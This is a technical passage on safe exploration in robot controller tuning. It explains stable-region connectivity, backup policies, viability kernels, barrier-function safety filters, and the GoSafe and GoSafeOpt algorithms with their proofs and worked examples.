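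Allowing a₃ to vary connects the two regions. Stability now requires a₃ > -1 and a₃ + (0.5 + a₁)(0.5 + a₂) > 0. The engineer can raise a₃ to 1, move a₁ and a₂ together from one region to the other, and lower a₃ back to zero, and the system stays stable throughout. An extra parameter can thus connect separate safe regions, but it enlarges the search space, and the engineer has to know which parameter to add.

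Fixing gains doesn't always split the stable region. Bi and Lavaei, in *Identifying the Connectivity of Feasible Regions for Optimal Decentralized Control Problems*, study systems in which every state has its own command. If the gains from each state to its own command are free, the stable region stays connected no matter which other gains are zero. It also stays connected with up to n - 2 gains fixed at zero, as long as the missing links don't form a loop through several states. Their counterexample with n - 1 such zeros shows that this limit can't be raised.

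### Regions that only look separate

Two safe regions are disconnected if every continuous path between them passes through an unsafe setting. A search may stop at the edge of its safe set even when the regions are connected, because it has run out of trials or cannot get through a narrow safe passage. If a finer search also fails, the regions may still be connected by an even narrower passage.

With one parameter, a single unsafe setting between two safe ones proves that they lie in separate safe regions. With two or more parameters, a path might go around that setting, so a proof must show that unsafe settings block every path. A safe search on hardware can't gather this evidence because it would have to test unsafe settings. Showing that two safe settings are connected is easier, since it takes only one safe path between them.

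Separate regions can also look connected. Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, constructed a system with three states that is stable on both sides of a gain of about 0.340 but not at that gain, where it oscillates forever. Trials at 0.33 and 0.35 would not reveal this. The paper uses the example to correct earlier proofs of the n/2 limit, which had assumed that stable and unstable intervals alternate. Such a gap may not matter for a safe search, because an oscillation that doesn't grow can stay within the safety limits.

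### Finding out before the first trial

An engineer with a simulator can run it on a grid of settings, mark the safe ones and check whether they form one group or several. Unsafe trials do no damage in simulation, and the simulator can evaluate the actual constraint g, including overshoot and the real length of a rollout. The main weakness is the grid's spacing. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (2026) warns that a grid may miss regions smaller than its step. In the cubic example, a grid of 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on misses the lower stable interval, so only one stable region appears.

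A Lipschitz constant L_a can make the grid result rigorous for the simulator. If two neighbouring settings are a distance h apart and both have a margin of at least L_a h/2, every setting on the line between them is safe. A chain of such pairs proves that two regions are connected. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of gains. At 100 values per gain, two gains take 10,000 runs and five take ten billion.

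The alternative is to linearize the model around the operating point and compute the stable regions exactly. Gryazina and Polyak say the main limitation of their approach is that it handles only one or two parameters. The common PID controller has three gains (proportional, integral and derivative), but once the proportional gain is fixed, the boundaries in the other two are straight lines, so an engineer can map the stable regions for one value of the proportional gain at a time. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* describes software that computes the boundary curves in exact arithmetic and tests one point in each region. In its two-parameter example, the curves divide the parameter plane into seven regions, and only one, a triangle, is stable.

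For larger systems in which every state has its own command, Bi and Lavaei offer a fast test that needs only the list of gains fixed at zero. If the test succeeds, the stable region is connected whatever the system's physics, but a failure doesn't show that the region is disconnected.

All these answers depend on the model's accuracy. A linearized model ignores motor limits and is valid only near its operating point, and its regions describe stability, not g. Small errors can also change the number of regions. Feng and Lavaei's example has four regions, which merged into one when they added damping of 0.2 but remained separate when they removed the same amount. An engineer who doesn't know the friction in a joint precisely should therefore repeat the calculation for several plausible values. If a second region appears for all of them, it is probably worth looking for on the real machine.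 Using a setting from that region as a second safe seed requires much more confidence in the model, because the model must be right about that particular setting, which would be untested until the first trial.

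## Backup policies and states from which recovery is possible

An engineer can safely try a setting that nobody has certified as safe if something stops the trial before it does damage. A computer that reads the robot's state many times a second can do this by switching to another policy while the robot is still safe. SafeOpt does not use this option, as Baumann and colleagues point out in their paper on GoSafe.

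In the running example, where the limit is 0.5, the setting a = 0 is unsafe. Half a unit of time into a trial of this setting, the state has reached 0.39. If the computer then switches to the safe seed a = 0.8, the state falls back towards 0.28 without exceeding the limit, so the computer has tried an unsafe setting safely. If the next trial uses a = -1.2, on the far side of the gap, the state rises to 0.148 and stays there. The computer never has to switch, and the search has found the best setting without certifying any setting in between. The difficulty is knowing, at every moment of such a trial, that switching would still keep the state within the limit.

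### Safety from a given state

So far g(a) has described a whole trial that starts from x0. To judge a switch in the middle of a trial, the search needs to know whether a policy is safe from the state the system is in at that moment. Baumann and colleagues begin with a constraint on single states, ḡ(x), which is at least 0 when the state x is acceptable. In the example, ḡ(x) = 0.5 - |x|. The safety of a pair (a, x) is then the lowest value of ḡ on the trajectory that starts in x and follows policy a from there on:

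$$g(a,x) = \min_{t \ge 0} \bar g(x(t)), \qquad x(0) = x.$$

The earlier g(a) is the special case g(a, x0). A backup policy for the state x is a policy a for which g(a, x) is known to be at least 0.

Sukhija and colleagues call an experiment safe if ḡ(x(t)) is at least 0 at every moment, whichever policy is running. The interrupted trial of a = 0 is safe by this definition because ḡ never falls below 0.107, even though g(0, x0) is -0.5.

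### Every state on a safe rollout has a backup policy

A seven-joint arm has a 14-dimensional state, so testing policies from every possible state would be infeasible. But one safe rollout provides a backup policy for every state it passes through, as Sukhija and colleagues prove in a few lines.

Suppose that a is safe from x0 and that its rollout passes through the state x1 at time t1. If the system is ever in x1 again and follows the same policy, it goes through exactly the states that came after x1 in the rollout, because its future depends only on its present state (the Markov property). Therefore

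$$g(a,x_1) = \min_{t \ge t_1} \bar g(x(t)) \ \ge\ \min_{t \ge 0} \bar g(x(t)) = g(a,x_0) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The inequality holds because the minimum over part of a trajectory can't be lower than the minimum over all of it. It doesn't matter how the system reached x1, so an untested policy may have brought it there. GoSafeOpt collects its backup policies this way, while GoSafe also runs experiments from other starting states.

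The margin at x1 may be larger than the margin at x0. If the arm clears the obstacle by 6 centimetres and then moves away from it, the later part of the rollout has a larger margin than the whole rollout. A search that measures only g(a, x0) is limited to the 6-centimetre margin.

The proof assumes that the state includes everything that affects the future, so it gives the methods less support when the sensors miss some of it. In one of Sukhija and colleagues' simulations, an arm had to follow a moving target along a path, so they included the target's progress in the state. Without it, the same position and velocity could have led to different futures.

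The definition of g(a, x) covers all future time, but a real rollout ends. If a ten-second rollout passes through x1 after eight seconds, it shows only that the policy is safe from x1 for two seconds. A new trial, also ten seconds long, that reaches x1 after three seconds needs a backup that is safe for seven. The shorter evidence is enough if the rollout ends in a condition that the policy can maintain, such as an arm at rest.

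### Why a limit on accumulated cost breaks the argument

When the constraint applies to each state separately, the safety margin of an interrupted trial is the smaller of the margins before and after the switch to the backup policy. The trial is therefore safe if both parts are safe. Sukhija and colleagues point out that this does not hold when the constraint limits a cost that accumulates over the trial.

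Suppose a motor may use at most 10 units of energy per trial. An untested policy uses 7 units before the switch, and the backup policy uses another 6 before the end. Each part stays within the limit, but the trial uses 13 units. The inheritance argument still works, since the rest of a rollout can't use more energy than the whole rollout did, but joining parts of two different rollouts can exceed the limit. GoSafeOpt therefore only accepts constraints that are a minimum along the trajectory, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

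An engineer could avoid this problem by including the energy used so far in the state. The limit then applies to each state separately, as the theory requires. However, old rollouts become less useful as backups. If the limit is 10 units, a rollout that passed through some position after using 2 may need up to 8 more, so it no longer provides a backup for a trial that arrives there after using 7.

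### Recoverable states and the viability kernel

A state is recoverable if at least one available policy keeps the system safe from then on. With 𝒜 as the set of all parameter settings, the recoverable states are

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, x : g(a,x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } a \in \mathcal{A} \,\}.$$

Control theorists usually work with a larger set, the viability kernel. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define it as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure at all times with probability 1. This allows any policy at all, including ones that no setting in 𝒜 can produce. Four sets therefore lie inside one another:

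$$\text{known backup} \ \subseteq\ \text{recoverable} \ \subseteq\ \text{viability kernel} \ \subseteq\ \{x : \bar g(x) \ge 0\}.$$

In the running example, the last three sets are identical because a = 0.8 keeps the system safe from any state between -0.5 and 0.5. The sets differ when the system has momentum.

Take a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the wall it hasn't touched anything, but it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second whatever the driver does. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives the general reason for caution: a controller that only avoids failure at each step may reach a state from which failure is inevitable. A computer that watches only the distance would switch too late, and no fixed threshold on the distance is right for every speed, since at 10 metres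 per second the car needs only 6.25 metres. If p is the distance, s the speed towards the wall and b the strongest braking, the car is in the viability kernel exactly when

$$s^2 \le 2bp.$$

Now suppose that the only available policies brake at 4 metres per second squared. The car then needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At that speed and 30 metres from the wall, it is still in the viability kernel because full braking would stop it in time, but it is not recoverable because none of the available policies would. A search with these backup policies has to interrupt its trials much earlier than one that can brake fully.

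A pendulum that a weak motor balances upright is a less obvious case. Let θ be its angle from upright in radians. For small angles, suppose that gravity accelerates it by 25θ and the motor can counter this with a command v of at most 5 in either direction:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = 25\,\theta - v, \qquad |v| \le 5.$$

Whether the motor can catch the pendulum depends on q = θ + 0.2 dθ/dt, which follows dq/dt = 5q - 0.2v. If q is above 0.2, q keeps growing even at full torque, and the pendulum falls. If q is between -0.2 and 0.2, the motor can hold q steady, and the angle settles towards q. The motor can therefore catch a pendulum that passes through the upright position at up to 1 radian per second. Away from upright, the limit also depends on the direction of motion. At an angle of 0.1, the motor can catch a pendulum that is falling at up to 0.5 radians per second or swinging back at up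 to 1.5.

With a model of the system, an engineer can compute the viability kernel on a grid. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a procedure that starts with all state-action pairs that avoid immediate failure. It removes every pair that leads to a state outside the current set, then removes the states that have no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. According to *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), a policy is safe if and only if it always keeps the system in the kernel. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the definition to require only that the system stay safe with high probability for a finite time, which suits trials that end.

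GoSafe and GoSafeOpt have no such model, so they can only use the smallest of the four sets, the states with a known backup. A state can be certain to be recoverable and still have no known backup. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two equally likely maps of an environment, where the way back from one place goes through a different door on each map. A way back definitely exists, but either choice of door is wrong half the time. A search therefore needs one specific policy that works with high probability before it lets a trial continue.

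### Safety filters and barrier functions

Engineers have long used software that overrides a controller when the system nears danger. A safety filter, for example, checks each command the controller sends to the machine and changes it only if necessary. Sukhija and colleagues distinguish their method from these filters because the filters need a model of the system, either given in advance or learned along the way.

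Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is at least 0 on a set of safe states. The filter picks the command closest to the one the controller wanted, subject to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system comes to the edge of the set, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, h can be the distance that would be left after full braking, p - s²/(2b). If v is the braking command, dh/dt is -s(1 - v/b). Far from the wall the filter lets the car coast, and at the edge it demands full braking. To calculate this, the filter has to know how the command changes the speed.

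Finding a suitable h is hard for complicated machines with limited motors. A backup control barrier function makes this easier by starting from a small set of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the system forever. The software simulates the backup controller from the current state. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in the small set within a fixed time, the current state belongs to a larger safe set, and the filter chooses commands that keep the system in that larger set. Requiring the run to end in the small set also solves the problem of rollouts that end too soon, because the backup controller can keep the system there.

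The size of this set depends on the backup controller. In *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on a mass with limited acceleration that must stay between two walls, much like the car. The standard method needs a gentle controller that can keep the mass in the small set without reaching the motor's limits. The certified set grew considerably when they used a controller with 30 times the gain to bring the mass back and the gentle one only at the end. In a simulated quadrotor landing between walls, the standard method kept the quadrotor safe but never got it to the landing spot. The quadrotor did reach the spot with a version that also adjusted the gains during the flight.

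Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup policy to return to the small set as quickly as possible. The trained policy needs no safety proof of its own, because the software checks it by simulation each time. The method kept a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state safe in every run. However, it requires known dynamics and a small set in which a controller is proven to keep the system.

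Of the filters, model predictive shielding is the most similar to GoSafe. It is one of three methods that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares. At every update, it simulates the new policy for one more time step, followed by the backup policy. If this combined run is safe, the new policy continues. Otherwise, the backup takes over. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt also check whether a backup will still work after the next step, but they do so using past experiments and limits on how fast things can change.

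Kim and colleagues point out that these filters may interrupt a policy that would have stayed safe by itself, because the decision depends on whether the backup could still rescue the system. GoSafe has the same weakness. In the running example, the rollout of a = 0.8 visits the states from 0 to 0.28. A search that relied on backups from only these states would let a = -1.2 finish but would interrupt a = -0.6, which is also safe and settles at 0.41. The search needs backups for more states to interrupt fewer safe trials.

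Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use no backup controller. When their filter can't find a command that is certainly safe, it tries the one with the best optimistic estimate and learns from the result. They prove that the system stays safe with high probability if the filter can do this fast enough, and they tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. The method starts with no knowledge of the dynamics, but the engineer has to supply a valid barrier function. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that the system can recover from every state in the safe set.

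### Exploration that can always return home

Moldovan and Abbeel study recovery in Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions with partly random results. Most exploration algorithms for these processes assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly again after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to policies that keep it able to return. If someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy must bring it to its home state with at least a chosen probability.

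Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute efficiently. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the return likely enough. They ran it on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, including a problem based on Martian terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the idea with SafeOpt for a rover exploring an unknown map.

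Requiring a robot to return home is stricter than requiring it to stay safe. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) notes that a robot may be able to avoid failure forever even when obstacles block its way to a target. Being stranded is a failure for a rover that nobody can fetch. But when an engineer tunes a robot arm, each trial starts from x0 again anyway, so a backup policy only has to keep the arm safe until the trial ends.

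### SOOPER: a backup policy with a budget

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, handles the accumulated costs that GoSafeOpt excludes. It starts with a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data, and uses it as the backup. While a new policy runs, SOOPER keeps track of the cost so far. The new policy may give the command v in state x at step t only if

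$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(x, v) < D.$$

Here c is the cost so far, D is the budget and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of giving this one command and then following the backup policy. In the motor example, without discounting, a backup policy that needs 6 of the 10 units would have to take over before the new policy had used 4.

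The estimate comes from a learned model of the dynamics, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. SOOPER also trains its new policies in this model. A simulated run ends as soon as the backup would have to take over, and the policy then receives only the reward that the backup is expected to earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup whenever it can safely earn more by continuing.

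Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget. They also prove that the average reward approaches that of the best policy within the budget, not just the best one near the backup. This result assumes that the planner finds the optimal policy in the learned model, but the neural networks used in practice can only approximate that policy. In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and stayed within the budget throughout training.

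The budget limits the expected cost, so a single run may exceed it. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular states to future work. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt do guarantee, with high probability, that the system never enters a forbidden state, and they need no model of the dynamics.

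## GoSafe: learning which states and policies are safe together

SafeOpt's safe set contains parameters that are considered safe only for trials starting from x0. The safe set of GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains pairs (a, x) for which policy a keeps the system safe with high probability when it starts in state x. GoSafe searches for an optimum among the pairs with x = x0, as SafeOpt does, and takes its backup policies from the other pairs.

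In the running example, the state moves steadily from its starting value towards 1/k(a). The largest offset in a run is therefore either the starting one or the final one:

$$g(a,x) = 0.5 - \max\big(|x|,\ 1/k(a)\big).$$

A pair is safe if |x| is at most 0.5 and |a| is at least 0.5. GoSafe doesn't have this formula, so it must learn from trials which pairs are safe.

### The rule for adding pairs

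The Gaussian process now has to predict a result for every pair, so its kernel must measure how similar two pairs are. Berkenkamp and colleagues had already described such a kernel for pairs of parameters and contexts, which are outside conditions such as a robot's battery level. It is the product of a kernel for the parameters and a kernel for the context, so a trial's result affects the prediction for another pair only if both the parameters and the contexts are similar. GoSafe can model the starting state in the same way, although it chooses the starting state, whereas the environment sets the context.

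States vary continuously, but the algorithm can only keep a finite list of pairs. It therefore lays a grid over the state space, fine enough that every state x is within a distance μ of its nearest grid state, written [x]. A second Lipschitz constant, L_x, bounds how fast g can change with the starting state. After each trial of a certified pair, GoSafe updates the safe set by

$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup \{\, (a',x') : l_n(a,x) - L_a\, d(a,a') - L_x\,\big(d(x,x') + \mu\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } (a,x) \in S_{n-1} \,\}.$$

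The first two terms come from SafeOpt. The lower bound l accounts for noise and prediction error, and L_a d(a, a') allows for the new policy being worse than the old one. L_x d(x, x') does the same for the new starting state. The last term, L_x μ, is needed because the list contains only the grid state x', while the real system may be up to μ away from it when it needs the policy. With several constraints, a pair must pass this test for each one.

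The union with the old set is needed because, without it, a pair whose lower bound is between 0 and L_x μ would fail the test against itself and drop out of the safe set. The published conference paper had this error, which the online version corrects. The safe seed consists of pairs (a, x0) that must be safe by a margin of more than L_x μ.

In the example, L_x = 1 is valid because the margin never changes by more than the starting state does. Let the grid states be 0.02 apart, so that μ = 0.01, and assume again that measurements are exact and that the search relies on the Lipschitz constants alone. The seed a = 0.8 has a margin of 0.219 when started from x0. The search can therefore certify the same policy for starting states up to 0.20, since 0.219 - (0.20 + 0.01) is positive, but not for 0.22, where the result is negative.

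### The three stages

At every iteration, GoSafe checks three kinds of trial in a fixed order and runs the first one that applies.

The first stage is SafeOpt, with every trial starting from x0. Written for pairs, its selection rule is

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a:\ (a,x_0)\, \in\, G_n \cup M_n} \ \max\{\, w_n^f(a,x_0),\ w_n(a,x_0) \,\},$$

where w = u - l is the width of the interval for g, and w^f is the width for f. The stage continues as long as the largest width exceeds the precision ε. In the example, it ends with a = 1, the best setting on the right, whose margin is 0.30. By the update rule, this setting is then certified for starting states from -0.28 to 0.28.

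In the second stage, the algorithm also chooses the starting state. It still runs only certified pairs, and picks

$$(a_n, x_n) = \arg\max_{(a,x)\, \in\, G_n} w_n(a,x).$$

This stage omits the maximizers and the uncertainty about f because performance matters only from x0. It only enlarges the safe set, and it ends when no expander has an interval for g wider than ε. In the example, a trial of a = 1 that starts at 0.28 has a margin of 0.22, which certifies the policy up to 0.48. The next grid state, 0.50, would need a margin of 0.03 at 0.48, but the margin there is only 0.02. Similarly, a trial from -0.28 certifies the policy down to -0.48. Baumann and colleagues point out that the resulting map of states with a known backup is useful by itself.

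Sometimes the second stage can already get past an unsafe gap. Suppose that middle gains make the robot arm overshoot when it starts far from the target, but not when it starts at rest close by. The search can then certify low gains for a start near the target, raise the gains there step by step, and move the starting state back to x0 with high gains. The earlier proof about unbroken paths still holds, but the path now runs through pairs of settings and starting states. Safe regions that are separate for x0 may therefore be connected through other starting states. This doesn't work in the running example, because settings between -0.5 and 0.5 exceed the limit from every starting state.

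The third stage makes the global steps. It tries pairs outside the safe set, but only from starting states x for which the set already contains some policy:

$$(a_n, x_n) = \arg\max_{(a,x)\, \notin\, S_n \cup E_n} \ \max\{\, w_n^f(a,x),\ w_n(a,x) \,\} \quad \text{with } (a',x) \in S_n \text{ for some } a'.$$

E is the list of interrupted trials. If a trial finishes without interruption, GoSafe adds the pair to the safe set and checks the stages again from the first. When it finds a new region from x0, it therefore takes ordinary SafeOpt steps there first, then searches for further backups, and only then takes more global steps.

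Skipping the second stage would make the third interrupt more safe trials. After the first stage, the example has backups only for states up to 0.28, so every setting between -0.82 and -0.5 would trigger the backup policy although it is safe. If the parameter range ended at -0.8 instead of -1.2, the search would interrupt every trial on the left. After the second stage, the only safe settings the search still interrupts are those between -0.53 and -0.5.

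The order of the stages saves trials but doesn't affect safety. Baumann and colleagues remark that the stages could alternate and would converge to the same result, but with many more interrupted trials that the search would have to repeat later.

### The border and the list of interrupted trials

During a global step, the computer checks whether the system has reached the border of the safe set. Baumann and colleagues define the border as all grid states x̃ for which the safe set contains a backup policy, but contains none for the grid state [x] of some state x less than 2μ from x̃.

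In the example, the border states after the second stage are -0.48 and 0.48. When the nearest grid state to x(t) is a border state, the computer switches to a policy in the safe set for that state and runs it until the end of the trial. When x(t) reaches 0.47 in a trial of a = 0, the nearest grid state becomes 0.48. The computer then switches to a = 1, and the state falls back towards 0.20.

GoSafe adds the pair to the list of interrupted trials and stores the state in which it intervened. The setting may still be safe, so GoSafe checks the stored states after every iteration. If the safe set has grown past a stored state, so that the state is no longer on the border, GoSafe removes the corresponding pair from the list and the third stage may select it again.

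Suppose, for instance, that the search had tried a = -0.6 right after the first stage and stopped the trial at the old border of 0.28. Once the border had moved to 0.48, the search could try this setting again. The second trial would settle at 0.41, and the setting would enter the safe set. A second trial of a = 0 would end at the new border, and because that border can't move any farther in this example, a = 0 would stay on the list permanently.

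### Why every trial stays safe

The safety theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt's, and also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous and that L_x is known. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 - δ, the state satisfies ḡ(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every moment of every trial, including the global steps. If the confidence bounds hold, the rest of the argument is deterministic.

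The proof depends on the reserve of L_x μ in the update rule. Whenever a certified pair (a, x) certifies a new one,

$$g(a',x') \ \ge\ l_n(a,x) - L_a\, d(a,a') - L_x\, d(x,x') \ \ge\ L_x\,\mu,$$

so the new pair is safe with some margin to spare.

A trajectory must touch the border of the region with known backups before leaving it. Let t2 be the first time at which the nearest grid state has no certified policy. Lipschitz dynamics make the trajectory continuous, so at some time t1 shortly before, the state was less than μ away from x(t2). The grid state [x(t1)] is at most μ away from x(t1), so it is less than 2μ away from x(t2). Since [x(t1)] has a certified policy and [x(t2)] has none, [x(t1)] is on the border by definition, which is why the definition uses a distance of 2μ.

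At the border, the computer looks up a policy a' for the grid state [x(t1)], although the system is really in x(t1). The reserve covers the difference:

$$g(a',x(t_1)) \ \ge\ g(a',[x(t_1)]) - L_x\,\mu \ \ge\ 0.$$

The backup policy is therefore safe from the true state, and by the Markov property so is the rest of the trial.

Before the switch, some certified policy would have been safe from every state the trial visited. A policy can be safe from a state x only if x itself is acceptable, because the minimum that defines g(a', x) includes the value of ḡ at x. So ḡ was at least 0 up to the switch. If the trial never reaches the border, the same reasoning applies to its whole length, so GoSafe may add the pair to the safe set afterwards.

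A completed global step shows that g(a, x) is at least 0, but not that it is at least L_x μ, so the new pair may lack the reserve. This doesn't make switching to a backup unsafe, because GoSafe never has to rely on this pair as a backup at the border. The trial never touched the border, so its starting state isn't on the border, and it can't become a border state later because the safe set never shrinks. The conference version treated such pairs as having the full reserve, which is the other error that was later corrected.

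### What the pairs cost

The safe set now has one dimension for every parameter and one for every state variable. With 20 grid points per dimension, two parameters give 400 settings. Adding four state variables, as for a Furuta pendulum, gives 20⁶, or 64 million, pairs of settings and states. Adding six, as in a simulated robot-arm task that Sukhija and colleagues used for GoSafeOpt, gives 20⁸, or 25.6 billion. Storing just the two bounds on g, at 8 bytes each, takes about 1 gigabyte with four state variables and 410 gigabytes with six.

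These figures understate the difficulty of the larger system. GoSafe measures distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates, so the grid error μ grows with the number of state variables. If each state variable has a range of 1 and the grid points are 0.05 apart, μ is 0.10 with four state variables and 0.15 with six. Every pair in the larger system then needs a 50% larger reserve. Bringing μ back to 0.10 takes 30 grid points per state variable, or about 292 billion pairs.

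The number of trials limits GoSafe more than memory does. In *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) point out that fully exploring the joint space may take a number of experiments that grows exponentially with its dimension. They cite earlier work describing more than three dimensions, counting parameters and states together, as already challenging. The third stage adds to the number of trials because, in the worst case that the convergence proof allows for, GoSafe tries every eligible pair outside the safe set before the set grows again.

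The second stage also requires the engineer to start the system in whatever state the algorithm selects. A pendulum's state includes its velocity, so a trial may have to begin with the pole at a certain angle and already falling at a certain speed. Getting the pole into that state is itself a control problem, and Sukhija and colleagues note that the engineer has no model of the dynamics to solve it with. Finally, the computer has to check during the trial whether the state is on the border, which may take too long in high dimensions.

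### Shortcuts and what they give up

Baumann and colleagues suggest several ways to make the method affordable, and they used some of them on their own Furuta pendulum.

The second stage can keep the policy fixed and vary only the starting state. With four state variables, this leaves 160,000 starting states instead of 64 million pairs. The GoSafe paper recommends fixing a policy that is likely to be safe from many states, such as the best one found so far. The search then misses every backup that requires a different policy. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, fixing the gentler of two braking policies would rule out all states from which only the harder one stops in time.

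An engineer can also end the second stage early, either when the safe set seems big enough or after a fixed number of trials (100 on the pendulum). The safety guarantee still holds, because its proof works for a safe set of any size. But with a smaller set, the search interrupts more trials that would have been safe, possibly including the best one, so the guarantee of finding the optimum no longer applies.

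After an early stop, the global steps can all start from x0, with the algorithm simply picking the setting with the widest interval:

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a} \ \max\{\, w_n^f(a,x_0),\ w_n(a,x_0) \,\}.$$

This avoids further resets to unusual states. However, the formula ignores the list of interrupted trials, so an interrupted setting whose interval stayed wide would be chosen again immediately. On the pendulum, the authors entered a value of 0 for both f and g after each interruption, which narrows the interval there and moves the search elsewhere. These zeros are not measurements, so the theorem behind the confidence bounds doesn't cover them. If the computer stopped a safe setting too early, the zeros can also make that setting and its neighbours look worse than they are, because every completed trial on the pendulum earned a positive reward.

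The last modification is needed because the proof assumes that the computer measures the state continuously, but real sensors deliver separate measurements. If measurements arrive every 0.1 units of time in the running example, then during a trial of a = 0 the computer reads 0.451 at t = 0.6, which is not yet at the border. The next reading is 0.503, and the trial has already failed. Baumann and colleagues therefore switch to the backup policy as soon as the state comes within a distance η of the border. With η = 0.06, the computer would switch at t = 0.6, but it would also interrupt safe settings that settle above 0.42, which are those between -0.59 and -0.5 on the left-hand side. Baumann and colleagues say only that η must suit the dynamics and the sampling rate. An engineer who sets it too low loses the safety guarantee, and choosing it well requires knowing how far the state can move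 between two measurements.

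## GoSafeOpt: reusing safe trajectories as backups

GoSafe uses most of its trials and memory to learn which policies are safe from which states. GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija and colleagues published in its final form in 2023, gets this knowledge from trials it would run anyway. A safe trial passes through a sequence of states, and by the earlier inheritance proof, its policy is a backup policy for each of them. GoSafeOpt stores these states together with the policy. All its trials start from x0, so the engineer never has to start the robot in an unusual state.

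The safe set S contains only parameters again, as in SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt also keeps a list of backups, B. Each entry is a pair (a_s, x_s), where a_s is a policy that has completed a safe trial and x_s is a state that the computer measured during that trial. If the computer measures the state every Δt seconds, a safe trial of a adds its measurements to the list:

$$B_{n+1} = B_n \cup \{\, (a, x(0)),\ (a, x(\Delta t)),\ (a, x(2\Delta t)),\ \dots \,\}.$$

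The length of this list depends on the number of trials and measurements, not on the number of state variables. In one simulated arm task with six state variables, a trial lasted 2,000 time steps. Storing every state from 200 such trials would give 400,000 pairs and take about 19 megabytes, compared with 410 gigabytes for GoSafe's grid.

Sukhija and colleagues stored far fewer states in that task. They kept a random 50 of the states from the first 500 steps of each trial. Leaving out the later steps helps with the problem that trials end, because at least 1,500 more steps of safe behaviour followed each stored state. On the real arm, they drew states from the whole trial and assumed that the arm stays in its final state.

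GoSafeOpt has backups only for states near those visited in safe trials from x0. Velocity is part of the state, so if an arm has moved only slowly so far, GoSafeOpt has no backups for fast movements. The computer may then stop a trial with high gains that would have stayed safe. GoSafe could have looked for these backups by starting trials at high speed. Sukhija and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because GoSafe's additional backups are mostly for states that a good policy is unlikely to visit. They suggest combining the two methods in future work.

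### Local steps and global steps

The search begins with a local phase of ordinary SafeOpt steps, each of which also adds its rollout to the list of backups. The phase ends when SafeOpt's two stopping conditions hold together:

$$\max_{a \,\in\, G_{n-1} \cup M_{n-1}} \max\{\, w^f_{n-1}(a),\ w_{n-1}(a) \,\} < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad S_n = S_{n-1}.$$

Narrow intervals alone are not enough, because the latest measurement may have certified new settings that the search hasn't examined. An unchanged safe set alone isn't enough either, because measuring an expander again could raise its lower bound and certify more settings.

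The global phase then tries settings outside the safe set. It picks the one whose safety is most uncertain:

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a \,\notin\, S_n \cup E} w_n(a).$$

E is again the list of settings whose trials the computer interrupted. When there are several constraints, GoSafeOpt uses the widest of their intervals. GoSafe's third stage also used the uncertainty about the objective f, but GoSafeOpt does not use it here.

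While the trial runs, the computer checks the boundary condition at every measurement. If the trial passes every check, GoSafeOpt adds the setting to the safe set, stores the rollout and updates the Gaussian process with the measured values of f and g. It also raises the setting's lower bound l(a) to 0 if it was negative. The new measurement usually raises this bound further, and a setting can't certify any neighbours if its lower bound is 0. The search then returns to the local phase and expands from the new setting.

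If a check fails, the computer switches to a backup policy and runs it until the end of the trial. GoSafeOpt adds the setting to the list E and stores the state in which it intervened. These two records are called the fail sets. The results of an interrupted trial come from two different policies, so GoSafeOpt doesn't use them as measurements of f or g. The neighbours of the interrupted setting therefore stay as uncertain as before, and the next global step may well try one of them.

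GoSafeOpt doesn't store the states after the switch as backups either. The backup policy is safe from these states, but its margin there may be much smaller than l(a_s), which applies to a trial that starts at x0.

GoSafeOpt repeats the check for the stored states at every iteration. Like GoSafe, it removes a setting from the list E once its state passes. The whole search ends when the safe set has stopped growing and every remaining setting is in E. GoSafeOpt then returns the safe setting with the highest l^f.

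### The boundary condition

The check has to establish that a backup policy will still work at the next measurement. A trial may continue in state x only if the list contains a pair (a_s, x_s) with

$$l_n(a_s) \ \ge\ L_x\,\big(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\big).$$

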